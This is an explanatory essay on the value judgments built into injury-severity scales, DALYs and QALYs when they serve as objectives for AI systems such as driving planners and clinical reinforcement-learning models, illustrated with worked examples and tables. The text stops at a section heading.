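# Value judgments inside the harm metrics that AI systems optimise

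## What is a harm metric, and how does it become an AI system's objective?

A harm metric is a rule that assigns a number to an injury, illness or death so that people can compare harms or add them up. Doctors, road-safety engineers and health economists built the best-known ones in the twentieth century to study crashes, diseases and treatments. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades a single injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life, and a total in DALYs is the years lost to death plus the weighted years lived with disability. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) count the health people have instead of the health they lose, by multiplying years of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

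Software now also uses these numbers to make decisions. An AI system's objective function is the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise or minimise. The planning program in a self-driving car, for example, compares possible paths and takes the one with the lowest total penalty. If injury adds to the penalty, the objective function contains a harm metric. Sensors and hospital records rarely measure what people care about directly, such as a good recovery, so designers have the system optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Being alive 30 days after leaving hospital is a proxy for having recovered.

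A metric's exchange rate is the number of cases of one harm that it counts as equal to one case of another. Suppose a program must choose between two actions. Over a million uses, action A would kill one person, while action B would kill nobody but leave five people with permanent injuries. Suppose these figures are exactly right.

If the metric counts one death as equal to three permanent injuries, A has a harm score of 3 and B has a score of 5, so the program chooses A. If a death counts as ten injuries, A's score rises to 10 while B's stays at 5, so the program chooses B. The choice changes at five injuries per death. The crash data in this example are already perfect, so better data would not help anyone decide whether a death should count as more or less than five injuries.

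### Four choices in every metric

The exchange rate is one of four choices in every harm metric. The others are which harms count, how they rank, and whose harm goes into the total and how.

Leaving a harm out is the easiest choice to miss, because the metric doesn't show what was omitted. The Institute of Medicine's *Summarizing Population Health* (1998), a report from a US advisory body, called relying on death counts alone an ethical error of omission, since they miss the burden of disabling conditions that do not kill. A program that counted only deaths would take action B in the example above even if B injured five thousand people. The same report warned that adding disability to the count can bring errors of commission, because someone must then choose which aspects of health to measure and how much weight to give each.

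Tests of medical chatbots have a version of this problem. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that grades language models' answers to clinical questions, scores the harm of withholding needed help separately from the harm of stating something wrong. It overstates the gap in other work when it says that current AI safety benchmarks measure only wrong statements. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) also counted omissions when it graded AI advice on real requests from physicians to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a benchmark that did not count them would have missed most of the serious harm in those cases.

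Ranking harms also involves value judgments. Most people agree that a broken finger is less bad than a broken neck, but the harms in between are harder to rank. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) grades bad medical advice with harm classes from the World Health Organization. "Moderate" harm can include permanent loss of function, while "severe" harm includes "major" permanent loss. Deciding which losses are "major" requires judging which abilities matter most in a life, and two careful doctors could disagree.

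A harm metric can imply an exchange rate between harms even if nobody writes one down. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on the safety of chatbot advice, uses a seven-point severity scale on which death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin share the top grade. Adding or averaging those grades treats the three harms as equal, which is an exchange rate of one. At that rate, the program in the example takes action A despite the death.

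Designers may understandably be reluctant to rank harms, but their metric still weighs those harms against each other. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) declined to judge whether death or a lifelong injury is worse. They based their harm score on the chance of a MAIS3+ outcome, meaning that a person's worst injury has an AIS grade of 3 (serious) or higher. A serious injury that heals and an injury that kills both meet that threshold, so the score gives them equal weight.

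A harm metric also depends on whose harm it counts. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), existing planning research usually measures risk from the automated car's point of view, and the risk to other road users is generally different. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a "selfish" version of a simulated car that counted only the risk to itself and an "ethical" version that counted the risk to everybody. Even the selfish version put other people at less risk than a version with no risk term, apparently because smoother driving protects everyone nearby. A narrow metric can therefore reduce the risk to people it leaves out, though only as a side effect.

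A metric that counts everybody still needs a rule for combining their gains and losses. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that if a planner simply adds up QALYs, gains of a twentieth of a QALY for each of twenty people cancel out one other person's loss of a whole QALY. Some people think that is right, while others object that the person who loses gets nothing from the twenty small gains, and no measurement of anybody's health can settle their disagreement.

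The weights often come from surveys that ask people to compare states of health, and even a flawless survey depends on researchers' decisions about what to ask and whom to ask. A health economist might still regard the weights as data, and the philosopher Schroeder grants in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that they report the values of the people who answered. But the choice of question affects which values the survey records, since one common format picks up people's attitudes to risk and another picks up their attitudes to sharing benefits among patients. Researchers also choose whether to ask people who live with a condition, and have often adapted to it, or members of the public, most of whom have never had it.

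### Three routes into an AI system

Harm metrics enter AI systems by three routes, and the route affects who can notice the weights and change them.

A planner can include the metric as a term in the function it minimises. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause, combine the resulting risks, and add penalties for discomfort and slow progress. The car then follows the path with the lowest total. Engineers can adjust this kind of system fairly easily, because changing a weight changes the next path the car picks, but a cyclist whose risk rises or falls as a result never sees the weight.

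A metric can also become a score that ranks people for something scarce. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score to help decide which patients are offered many of its donor livers. NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation there, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular donor's liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. Even if all those facts were accurate, the score would still reflect a choice to rank patients by extra survival.

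Ranking rules can raise this issue without AI, as a current case in heart transplants shows. On 2 December 2026 the same body announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The new rule changes only the order in which patients are offered hearts. Under the old rules, children ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families had pressed for the change because children were waiting five times longer.

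The remaining way for a harm metric to become an objective is through training and testing. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying to collect as much reward as possible, so the reward is its objective function. When a training run ended, Li and Okhrin's simulated car received 25 points for reaching its destination, lost 10 for hitting another vehicle, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. This part of the reward therefore treats running off the road as exactly as bad as hitting a cyclist, and two collisions with pedestrians as equal to three with vehicles. Their full method also has a separate limit on risk, so these points don't represent all of its ethics, but they still set how much each harm counts relative to the others. A reward is also harder to revise than a planner's cost term, because its effects are spread through the trained program,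 and changing a weight usually means training again.

Benchmarks influence AI systems less directly. Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors increasing weights in their overall score. These weights help determine which system ranks first, and so which one a hospital might buy or a developer might try to copy, but they do not control any chatbot's answers.

### What makes a value judgment hidden

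"Hidden" value judgments, whether or not anyone concealed them, include those that nobody documented, those that came with a metric borrowed from another use, and those that look like plain measurement.

Documentation is the simplest remedy, at least in theory. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) observed in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that the choice of factors in an objective function and the weights given to them embed values in a system, whether or not its makers set them explicitly. They advised developers to record these trade-offs and the reasons for them.

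A published weight can still mislead. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained a program to suggest hourly drug doses that would reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. They explain that survival should outweigh any possible improvement in pain, so the program's objective penalises a death ten times as heavily as an entire stay at the top of the pain scale. They list this ratio among the hyperparameters, the technical settings of the training run.

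Another of those settings, the discount factor, changes what the ratio means. It makes a penalty count for 1% less for each hour until it occurs. The penalty for a death comes only in the last hour of the stay, while the pain penalties are spread over the whole stay and so shrink less. For a patient at the start of a ten-day stay, this works out to a death weighing about 2.4 times as much as constant maximum pain. At the start of a twenty-day stay, a death weighs only about 0.4 times as much. The discount factor, which looks like a purely technical setting, therefore helps determine how the program weighs pain against death.

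Value judgments probably go unnoticed most often when designers borrow an existing metric. Designers of AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often build rewards from existing hospital scores, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes. One is the SOFA score, which doctors devised to describe organ failure by adding up grades for six organ systems. The total is a convenient summary, but when it is used as a reward, one grade of kidney failure counts exactly as much as one grade of breathing failure, regardless of how a patient would compare them. *medDreamer* (2025) combines changes in SOFA with changes in lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe illness. Clinicians set the constant weights for this combination in advance, but the equal weights inside SOFA were already part of the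 score. Similarly, when Li and Okhrin reused the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues, they also adopted its equal treatment of death and serious injury.

As an extreme case of careless borrowing, Schroeder imagines an economist who discounts future health by 3% a year because the equation he copied from a textbook did so. Under Schroeder's own strict definition, a measure is value-laden only if someone shaped it for value-based reasons, so the copied 3% may not qualify. This test is sensible for judging a scientist's motives but less useful for judging software, because a program that uses a 3% rate behaves the same whether someone copied the rate or chose it carefully.

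Value judgments can also be mistaken for measurements. The 1990 edition of the Global Burden of Disease Study, a long-running effort to add up health losses worldwide, attributed 28 million lost years of life to malaria. Schroeder explains that this figure was a weighted total rather than a count of years. The researchers had given each lost year a weight that depended on the person's age and peaked at 25, partly because they thought people of some ages contribute more to society. They said so openly, but a reader who saw the figure in a table, or a programmer who loaded it into a model, would have had no reason to suspect the weighting.

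### Measuring harm and choosing by the measure

People commit to more value judgments when they use a metric to choose than when they use it only to measure. Schroeder compares this to flat-hunting. A person can measure the floor area of several flats without believing that a square foot of closet is as valuable as a square foot of kitchen, but picking a flat by floor area alone implies that belief. Similarly, a statistician can report a country's DALYs without taking a view on whether each one matters equally.

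Once a harm total becomes an optimiser's objective function, the optimiser will trade any unit of harm for any other whenever the total improves, so it treats all units as equal in value. Anand and Hanson (1997) made a related criticism of the DALY's supporters in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*. They argued that measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources require different information, and that allocating resources to minimise total DALYs is inequitable. Most participants, though not all, at an Institute of Medicine workshop in December 1997 took the milder view that summary measures of health were, for the time being, best suited to describing populations.

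The problem is partly unfairness and partly a mismatch between the metric and the decision it guides. The 1990 Global Burden of Disease Study counted disability that began in the period under study, while the 2010 edition counted disability that people were living with, whenever it began. If a country has eliminated a paralysing infection but still has many survivors, the 2010 method gives it a large burden. That figure is useful for planning wheelchairs and home care, but it misleads a program that decides where to send vaccines, because no vaccine can reduce it.

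Pain scores in intensive care show how a proxy can go wrong as an objective, even though they describe patients' pain reasonably well. Using records of 47,144 intensive-care stays, Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one program that took both pain and deaths into account and another that aimed only to reduce pain. They then checked how closely the doses clinicians had given matched each program's suggestions. A closer match with either program was associated with less pain. But a closer match with the pain-only program was also associated with slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.119), while a closer match with the other program was associated with fewer (−0.316). The programs' suggestions differed mainly for patients who had many other illnesses. These are correlations in old records, and no patient received the programs' doses, so they cannot prove that the pain-only program would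 have killed anyone. They do give a reason to worry about a system that optimises pain scores and gives no weight to survival.

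## What do injury-severity scales measure, and what do they miss?

The MAIS3+ threshold in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner comes from the AIS, a scale that crash investigators built to compare cars. Around 1970, US road-safety researchers wanted to know whether some car models caused worse head injuries than others in similar crashes, but had no standard way to grade head injuries. The AIS, first published in 1971, gave them one, as the epidemiologist Songer explains in *Measuring Injury Severity*.

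A trained coder looks up an injury's diagnosis in the AIS dictionary and reads off its grade. The grades are minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) and unsurvivable (6). The current revision, AIS 2015, has more than 2,000 terms according to *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), which publishes the dictionary, still used that revision for the app version it announced in September 2025 (AAAM, 2025).

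A panel of experts chose the grades. Songer lists four implicit criteria behind their judgments: threat to life, permanent impairment, length of treatment, and the energy involved in the injury. A reader can't tell from a grade of 3 how much each one contributed. In practice, threat to life counted most. The experts meant the grades to reflect more than the chance of dying, but *A review of the revised Functional Capacity Index as a predictor* (Palmer, Cameron and Gabbe, 2017) says researchers have known since the 1970s that the grades are weighted towards it.

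AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) Position Statement* describes a person's highest grade, the MAIS, as an objective and reliable basis for comparing countries. It is fair to call the MAIS reliable if two coders with the same hospital notes usually arrive at the same grade. Its objectivity is harder to accept, because the coders agree by looking up a judgment that the panel has already made. Later panels revise those judgments, and recent editions have moved some injuries between grades 2 and 4. The same patient can therefore fall above or below the MAIS3+ threshold depending on which edition the hospital uses.

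AIS grades are ordinal. They rank injuries by severity, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, so averages are hard to interpret. If one crash leaves two people with grade 1 and grade 5 injuries, and another leaves two people with grade 3 injuries, both average 3, but that doesn't mean the crashes were equally bad. Songer adds that the same grade may not mean the same severity in different parts of the body, such as the head and the leg.

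### From single injuries to whole patients

Most people who are badly hurt have several injuries, but MAIS records only the worst one. A person with one grade 3 fracture has the same MAIS as a person with five grade 3 injuries.

The Injury Severity Score (ISS), which Susan Baker and colleagues introduced in 1974, counts more of them. The coder finds the worst grade in each of six body regions (head or neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs, and skin), takes the three highest, squares them and adds the squares:

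ISS = a² + b² + c²

A single grade 5 injury scores 25, the same as a grade 4 and a grade 3 injury in different regions (16 + 9). Three grade 5 injuries in different regions score the maximum of 75, and any grade 6 injury automatically sets the score to 75.

Counting only one injury per body region can leave out severe injuries. Songer gives the example of a patient with grade 4 tears in the liver and kidney, a grade 3 bleed around the brain, a grade 2 cut to the tongue and some grazes. The liver and kidney are both in the abdomen, so only one of them counts, and the ISS is 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The torn kidney adds nothing to the score, even though the cut tongue adds four points. The New Injury Severity Score (NISS), from 1997, counts the three worst injuries wherever they are, which gives the same patient 16 + 16 + 9 = 41.

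Songer explains that the grades are squared because Baker and colleagues found that a sum of squares followed death rates more closely. *The injury severity score* recounts that they also conjectured that the score captured something fundamental about how the body responds to multiple injuries. But an ordinal scale can't by itself justify squaring, because the numbers 1 to 6 are only labels for an order. Another formula can keep the same order of grades and rank patients differently. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* describes an "exponential" score from 2014 that replaces each square with 3 raised to the power of the grade minus 2. The table compares the two formulas with a plain sum, counting uninjured regions as zero.

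| Injuries, in different regions | Plain sum | Sum of squares (ISS) | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade 5 | 5 | 25 | 27 |
| One grade 4 and one grade 3 | 7 | 25 | 12 |
| Two grade 4 | 8 | 32 | 18 |

Two grade 4 injuries count as worse than one grade 5 under the ISS, but as much better under the exponential score. Data on deaths can help researchers choose between the formulas if the aim is to predict death, but they can't show that the same formula is right for adding up pain or disability.

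The ISS has known weaknesses even as a predictor of death. Songer reports that the AIS alone correlates poorly with survival, which is partly why researchers developed the combined scores. Songer also reports that the ISS understates severe head injuries because it treats all body regions alike. The ISS leaves out the patient's age and previous health too. Older people fare worse than younger people with the same score, and about a fifth of patients in hospital with injuries already had another condition. TRISS, the most common model for predicting survival after injury, therefore uses the ISS as only one of its inputs. *The injury severity score* adds that researchers have judged the score almost entirely by its correlation with deaths, and have paid little attention to how it changes when one grade changes.

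The way the Injury Severity Score (ISS) weights injuries matters if a program optimises it. Reducing a grade 5 injury to grade 4 takes nine points off the ISS, while reducing a grade 2 injury to grade 1 takes off three. Preventing an injury to a fourth body region takes off nothing if the other three are at least as bad. A doctor using the ISS to describe a patient can still consider the fourth injury, but an optimiser with no other term for injury would not improve its score by preventing it.

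Whether someone counts as seriously injured also depends on the score used. AAAM gives an ISS above 15 as the usual cutoff for serious injury, so a person with a single grade 3 injury, which scores 9, falls below it. The same person counts as seriously injured under MAIS3+, the definition the European Union adopted in 2013.

### What the police record

All these scores require a hospital diagnosis, but many crash databases have only a police report. Police in the United States usually grade injuries on the KABCO scale, where K means killed, A a suspected serious injury, B a suspected minor injury, C a possible injury, and O no apparent injury. The officer chooses the grade at the roadside, based on what is visible and what people say, and may miss an injury such as a slow bleed inside the skull.

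Analysts convert police reports to MAIS grades using a table built from crashes that have both. If 15% of the people in police class A in those crashes had MAIS3+ injuries, analysts would estimate 150 such cases for every 1,000 people in that class. That total may be accurate for the country as a whole, but they would apply the same 15% to a motorway where the true share is 30% and to a town where it is 5%. A model trained on the converted data would underestimate the danger on the motorway and overestimate it in the town.

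The conversion also can't recover which part of the body was hurt, because class A can include both a broken leg and a brain injury. An officer will typically assign class C to someone with a sore neck and no visible wound, if the officer records an injury at all.

### Minor injuries that last and grave injuries that heal

Neck pain matters a great deal. In *Differences in Long-term Medical Consequences Depending on Impact Direction Involving Passenger Cars*, Stigson, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015) studied 36,743 people who were injured in cars and made claims to Folksam, a large Swedish insurer. They followed each person for at least three years. When someone had not recovered, doctors graded the permanent medical impairment from 1% to 99%, using a manual that all Swedish insurers share.

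Of 61,440 injuries, 5,121 left a permanent impairment of at least 1%. The AIS graded 80% of these as minor and 95% as minor or moderate. Stigson and colleagues say the car industry often uses a threshold of grade 3 or higher. A safety target that counted only injuries above that threshold would have missed 95% of the injuries that caused permanent impairment, and 80% of those that left an impairment of at least 10%, which is enough to affect everyday activities.

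Whiplash, a grade 1 neck injury, accounted for 64% of the injuries that left an impairment. Only about one in eight neck injuries left a lasting problem, but there were 27,078 neck injuries.

These figures come from insurance claims, and some claimants may have exaggerated. Neck strain also makes up about half of the injuries in Swedish claims but only a quarter of those among crash victims who go to hospital. Excluding every whiplash case leaves 36% of the lasting injuries. Injuries of grade 3 or higher account for only 5 of those 36 percentage points, so about six in seven of the remaining injuries would have had a grade of 1 or 2. The gap between the AIS and lasting harm therefore remains even without the whiplash claims.

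Some injuries with high AIS grades heal well. Swedish researchers have estimated the risk of permanent impairment for each grade and body region. The risk is 4% for a grade 3 chest injury and, if the patient survives, only 20% for a grade 5 chest injury. For a grade 1 neck injury it is 16.7%. The high grades for chest injuries make sense because these injuries can kill people quickly, but a high grade is a poor guide to how survivors will be living a few years later.

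Another example is a broken thigh bone, which usually has an AIS grade of 3 and so meets the MAIS3+ threshold. Lapostolle, Gadegbeku and colleagues (2009), in *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement*, used a scale that predicts impairment one year after an injury, from 0 for none to 6 for the most severe. No thigh fracture scores above 1. In their data for 2002 to 2006, 351 of 583 thigh fractures scored 0. These scores are predictions based on the type of fracture, though, and nobody checked whether those 351 people could walk properly a year later.

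### Three attempts to measure impairment

Lapostolle and colleagues used the Injury Impairment Scale (IIS). For this scale, thirty-five experts agreed on a score for each injury in the AIS dictionary, taking account of movement, thinking, the senses, sexual function, appearance and pain. This corrects the emphasis on death but requires new judgments, such as how bad a facial scar is compared with a stiff knee.

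The Functional Capacity Index (FCI), which US researchers developed in the 1990s, made those judgments in more detail. For each AIS injury, an expert panel estimated how well a person would function in ten areas, such as walking, a year later. Trauma staff, patients, students and other workers then weighted the areas and the levels within them. A formula combined the estimates and weights into one number per injury. *Functional Recovery Patterns* (McMurry, Poplin and Crandall, 2015) describes a version that runs from 0 for dead to 100 for full recovery.

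The estimates assumed a previously healthy survivor aged 18 to 34 who had only one injury and received good, timely care. Few real patients fit that description, and the index has predicted real outcomes badly. Palmer and colleagues report a study in which the agreement between predicted and observed scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The index overestimated loss of function in one group of patients, where at least twice as many people as predicted had none, and underestimated it in a group with leg injuries.

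A revised version came with the 2008 edition of the AIS dictionary. McMurry and colleagues compared its predictions with patients' own reports a year after a crash. Palmer and colleagues give the correlation as only 0.24, but add that it may not be very informative because the two measures use different scales. The revision still leaves out pain, and it predicts no lasting loss from whiplash. When Palmer and colleagues wrote their review, the weights in the revised index were not public either, so anyone using its scores accepted someone's view of how much walking matters compared with other abilities without being able to find out what that view was.

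The IIS and FCI can give widely different results for the same crashes. *A study of impairing injuries in real world crashes* (Barnes and Morris, 2009) applied both to 2,437 car occupants in Britain. The IIS predicted that 24% would have an impairing injury, and the FCI predicted 6%. Part of the gap may come from the different AIS editions behind the two scales, but a car maker deciding whether to spend money on preventing disability would still get very different estimates depending on the scale.

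Sweden's measure, the risk of permanent medical impairment (RPMI), is more empirical. Researchers derived it by following up injured people and counting how many still had an impairment. For someone with several injuries, they multiply the chances of escaping impairment from each one and subtract the result from 1. This treats the risks as independent, which is a simplification.

Suppose one person has a grade 3 chest injury, and another has a grade 1 neck injury and a grade 1 leg injury. The first person's risk of permanent impairment is 4%. The neck injury has a risk of 16.7% and the leg injury 17.6%, so the second person's risk is 1 − (0.833 × 0.824), or about 31%.

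| | Grade 3 chest injury | Grade 1 neck and leg injuries |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS | 3 | 1 |
| ISS | 9 | 2 |
| Counts as MAIS3+ | Yes | No |
| Risk of permanent impairment | 4% | 31% |

The first person scores worse on every measure taken directly from the AIS, but the second is nearly eight times as likely to have a permanent impairment. A planner whose only harm term was the probability of a MAIS3+ outcome would accept any number of injuries like the second person's to avoid one like the first's.

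The Swedish measure still depends on value judgments, even though it uses follow-up data. The insurers' manual rates the loss of a thumb tip as an 8% impairment, whiplash as up to 18%, and spinal cord injuries as 20% to 97%. Doctors apply these percentages regardless of the person's job or hobbies, so a violinist and a lawyer who lose the same thumb tip both get 8%. Researchers must then choose the percentage at which an injury counts as a permanent impairment. If they choose 1%, the loss of a thumb tip and near-total paralysis each count as one permanent impairment, much as MAIS3+ counts a serious injury and a death equally.

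### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Moving the impairment threshold changes which parts of the body seem to need the most protection. In Stigson and colleagues' data, 41.2% of leg injuries left an impairment of at least 1%, compared with 23.7% of arm injuries, 12.5% of neck injuries and 9.6% of head injuries. When the threshold is 10%, head injuries move from fourth place to first, at 5.6%, and leg injuries drop to 3.3%. Leg injuries often cause a small permanent impairment, while head injuries cause impairment less often but are more likely to cause a serious one. Both rankings are valid, but they use different definitions of a serious injury.

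The choice of AIS threshold has a similar effect. *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex* breaks down injuries to pedestrians and cyclists in three countries. Among Dutch women, 48% of injuries of grade 2 or higher were to the legs and 25% to the head. For injuries of grade 3 or higher, 30% were to the legs and 59% to the head. An engineer designing a car's front end to protect these women might soften the bumper if the threshold is grade 2, and the bonnet or windscreen frame if it is grade 3.

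The choice of measure also affects which road users seem most at risk. Tingvall, Ifver and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of adopting a MAIS 3 injury target for road safety*, found that most people killed on Swedish roads were in vehicles on fast roads. Lower thresholds for injury or impairment drew more attention to cyclists and pedestrians in towns. This table, based on Swedish hospital records from 2014, shows how large the differences can be. Its impairment figures are estimates from the RPMI.

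| People injured in Sweden, 2014 | Car occupants | Cyclists | Cyclists per car occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS3+ | 179 | 397 | 2.2 |
| Permanent impairment of at least 1% | 1,664 | 2,145 | 1.3 |
| Permanent impairment of at least 10% | 273 | 257 | 0.9 |

Cyclists are clearly a bigger problem than car occupants when injuries are measured by MAIS3+. Car occupants are slightly ahead on severe permanent impairment, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. The choice of measure changes the total even more than the ranking. Across all types of vehicle crash, 907 people had MAIS3+ injuries, but an estimated 4,937 had a permanent impairment of at least 1%, which is Sweden's own definition of a serious injury.

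Progress on one of these measures doesn't guarantee progress on another. According to the European Commission (2021), road deaths fell by 18% in the years after 2010, while the number of people seriously injured in 23 EU countries fell by only 1.6%. A safety program that tracked only deaths would have looked successful despite the small drop in serious injuries.

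## How do DALYs and QALYs weigh death against disability?

Whether European roads became much safer after 2010 or only slightly safer depends on how many serious injuries count as much as one death. DALYs and QALYs set that number by converting both harms into time.

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) traces the QALY to the early 1970s, when researchers wanted an index of the quality of health care. The DALY followed in 1993 as the unit for the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The DALY's designers described it as a variant of the QALY, standardised to compare countries.

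### The formulas

A DALY total has two parts. The first is years of life lost (YLL), which von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020), in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, write as a sum over age groups:

YLL = d₁l₁ + d₂l₂ + … + dₙlₙ

Here dᵢ is the number of deaths in age group i, lᵢ is the number of further years that a life table gives someone of that age, and n is the number of age groups. The second part is years lived with disability (YLD). For new cases of an injury or illness, the formula is

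YLD = I × DW × L

where I is the number of new cases, DW is the disability weight and L is the average duration in years. Since its 2010 round the GBD has counted existing cases instead, multiplying the number of people who have a condition during the year by its weight. Either way, the total is

DALYs = YLL + YLD

Under these formulas, one death counts as l years and one injury as DW × L years, so a death equals l ÷ (DW × L) injuries. If the injury lasts as long as the dead person would have lived, l and L cancel, leaving 1 ÷ DW. With a disability weight of 0.05, one death therefore equals twenty lifelong injuries.

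For injuries that heal, duration matters much more than the disability weight. In Tainio, Olkowicz and colleagues (2014), *Severity of injuries in different modes of transport*, the average lifelong injury on Swedish roads resulted in 14.7 years lived with disability (YLDs) and the average temporary one in 0.012, or about four days. Only 2% of the injuries were lifelong, but they accounted for 96% of all YLDs. Deciding which injuries last for life is therefore the most important step in the calculation. About 8% of injuries in the Folksam claims left a permanent impairment, so a different definition of "lifelong" could change the total greatly.

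The choice of life table also affects how much death weighs against disability. For each death, the GBD counts the years lost as the longest remaining life expectancy that any country has recorded at that age. National studies in Scotland, Austria and Estonia have used their own countries' life tables instead, which generally assign fewer lost years to each death. An older method counted only the years lost before a fixed age, often 75. With a cutoff of 75, a death at 76 added no lost years.

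The QALY total is

QALYs = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₘtₘ

In this formula, tⱼ is the number of years a person spends in health state j, qⱼ is the quality weight of that state, and m is the number of states. The benefit of a treatment is the QALYs with it minus the QALYs without it. Some surveys produce quality weights below zero for states that respondents consider worse than being dead. Prolonging life in such a state reduces the QALY total.

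The weights can cancel out large differences in survival. Turner and colleagues cite a study from England in which life expectancy at birth was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women, but quality-adjusted life expectancy was almost the same, at 68.21 years for men and 68.24 for women.

A Belgian comparison found that DALY and QALY weights rise together, but not linearly. Some analysts convert one into the other by subtracting it from 1, which assumes a linear relationship. The measures also treat death differently, because a QALY analysis compares a patient's life with what would have happened without treatment, while a DALY analysis compares it with a reference lifespan.

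Suppose a treatment postpones a death from 80 to 85, and the life table gives nine further years at 80 and six at 85. A patient in full health gains five QALYs, but the YLL falls only from nine to six, so the treatment averts three DALYs. For a patient with a severe long-term brain injury, which had a disability weight of 0.637 in the 2013 round of the GBD, the five extra years also add about 3.2 YLDs. This is more than the three DALYs averted, so the total rises slightly. A human analyst would probably notice that something had gone wrong, but an optimiser minimising DALYs would count the treatment as harmful.

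### When quality and length can be multiplied

Multiplying a quality weight by a number of years gives the right answer only for people with particular preferences. Pliskin and colleagues identified these preferences using expected utility theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

One condition, called independence, is that the weight for a health state must not depend on how long the state lasts. Someone who rates a year with severe back pain at 0.8 must also rate each of 30 such years at 0.8, so the pain cannot become easier or harder to bear over time. Another condition, constant proportional trade-off, is that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for a cure however long they have left. If 8 healthy years are as good as 10 with back pain, then 32 healthy years must be as good as 40 with back pain.

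The formula also requires people to be risk-neutral about length of life, meaning indifferent between one extra year for certain and a 50% chance of two. Researchers have tested this condition the most, and people consistently depart from it when they consider gambles with their own survival. If one treatment gives ten healthy years for certain, and another gives 21 healthy years half the time and otherwise kills the patient at once, a system that maximises expected QALYs picks the second, at 10.5 against 10. Many patients would surely refuse it. A newer framework called GRACE allows for risk aversion and treats the ordinary QALY as a special case.

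These conditions concern one person's preferences. Adding QALYs across people also requires the judgment that a QALY is equally valuable whoever gains it. Turner and colleagues write that DALYs have no equivalent derivation from individual preferences, but they also describe more recent work that derives both measures from a common set of principles for population health.

### Four questions that produce weights

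In a time trade-off, a respondent imagines living ten years with a condition and says how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of seven gives a quality weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with the condition and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills immediately. The weight is the probability of success at which the two options seem equally good.

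The time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different weights for the same condition, even when a person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose someone values a healthy life of t years at √t, which makes them cautious about gambles, and thinks ten years with a condition are as good as 6.4 healthy years. The time trade-off gives a weight of 0.64. In the standard gamble, the person chooses between ten years with the condition and a treatment that either gives them ten healthy years or kills them immediately. They value ten years with the condition at √6.4, or about 2.53, and ten healthy years at √10, or about 3.16. They therefore accept the treatment only if its chance of success is at least 2.53/3.16, or about 80%, which gives a weight of 0.80.

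Risk aversion may be one reason the two methods give different weights in practice. Attitudes to time also matter, because people who care mainly about the next few years will readily give up later ones, which lowers their time trade-off weights even if they don't find the condition especially bad.

Both methods are slow, so most QALY studies now use a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. Patients report their problems on a few dimensions of health, and researchers apply weights obtained earlier from the general public. The choice of dimensions limits which problems can affect the result. For example, researchers in Asia interviewed people in nine countries and built a questionnaire, the AP-7D, that includes being a burden to others, which is not a dimension of the EQ-5D.

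For the 1996 revision of the GBD, a small group of health professionals answered person trade-off questions, which are about other people's lives. In one form, they compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a condition. If they valued an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people as much as an extra year for 2,000 people with the condition, the disability weight was 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. In the other form, they compared extending healthy people's lives with curing the condition. If they valued an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people as much as curing 2,000 people for a year, the weight was again 0.5.

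The two forms can easily conflict. Someone who thinks every life is equally worth extending will answer 1,000 to the first, which gives even paralysis a weight of zero, but may still think a cure for paralysis is very valuable. Critics objected to the method partly because people answering the first form had to judge whether disabled lives were less worth extending.

The 2010 round replaced it with a much simpler question. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, showed respondents short descriptions of two imaginary people and asked which one was healthier. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered online. Respondents didn't have to consider giving up time, taking a risk or choosing whom to help.

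The researchers inferred how much conditions differ in severity from how often people disagreed. If respondents split evenly over which of two people is healthier, the conditions are probably about equally severe. If 84% choose the same person, the statistical model, a probit regression, places the conditions one unit apart on its scale. Using 379,492 answers, the model placed all 220 conditions on that scale.

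### Connecting the scale to death

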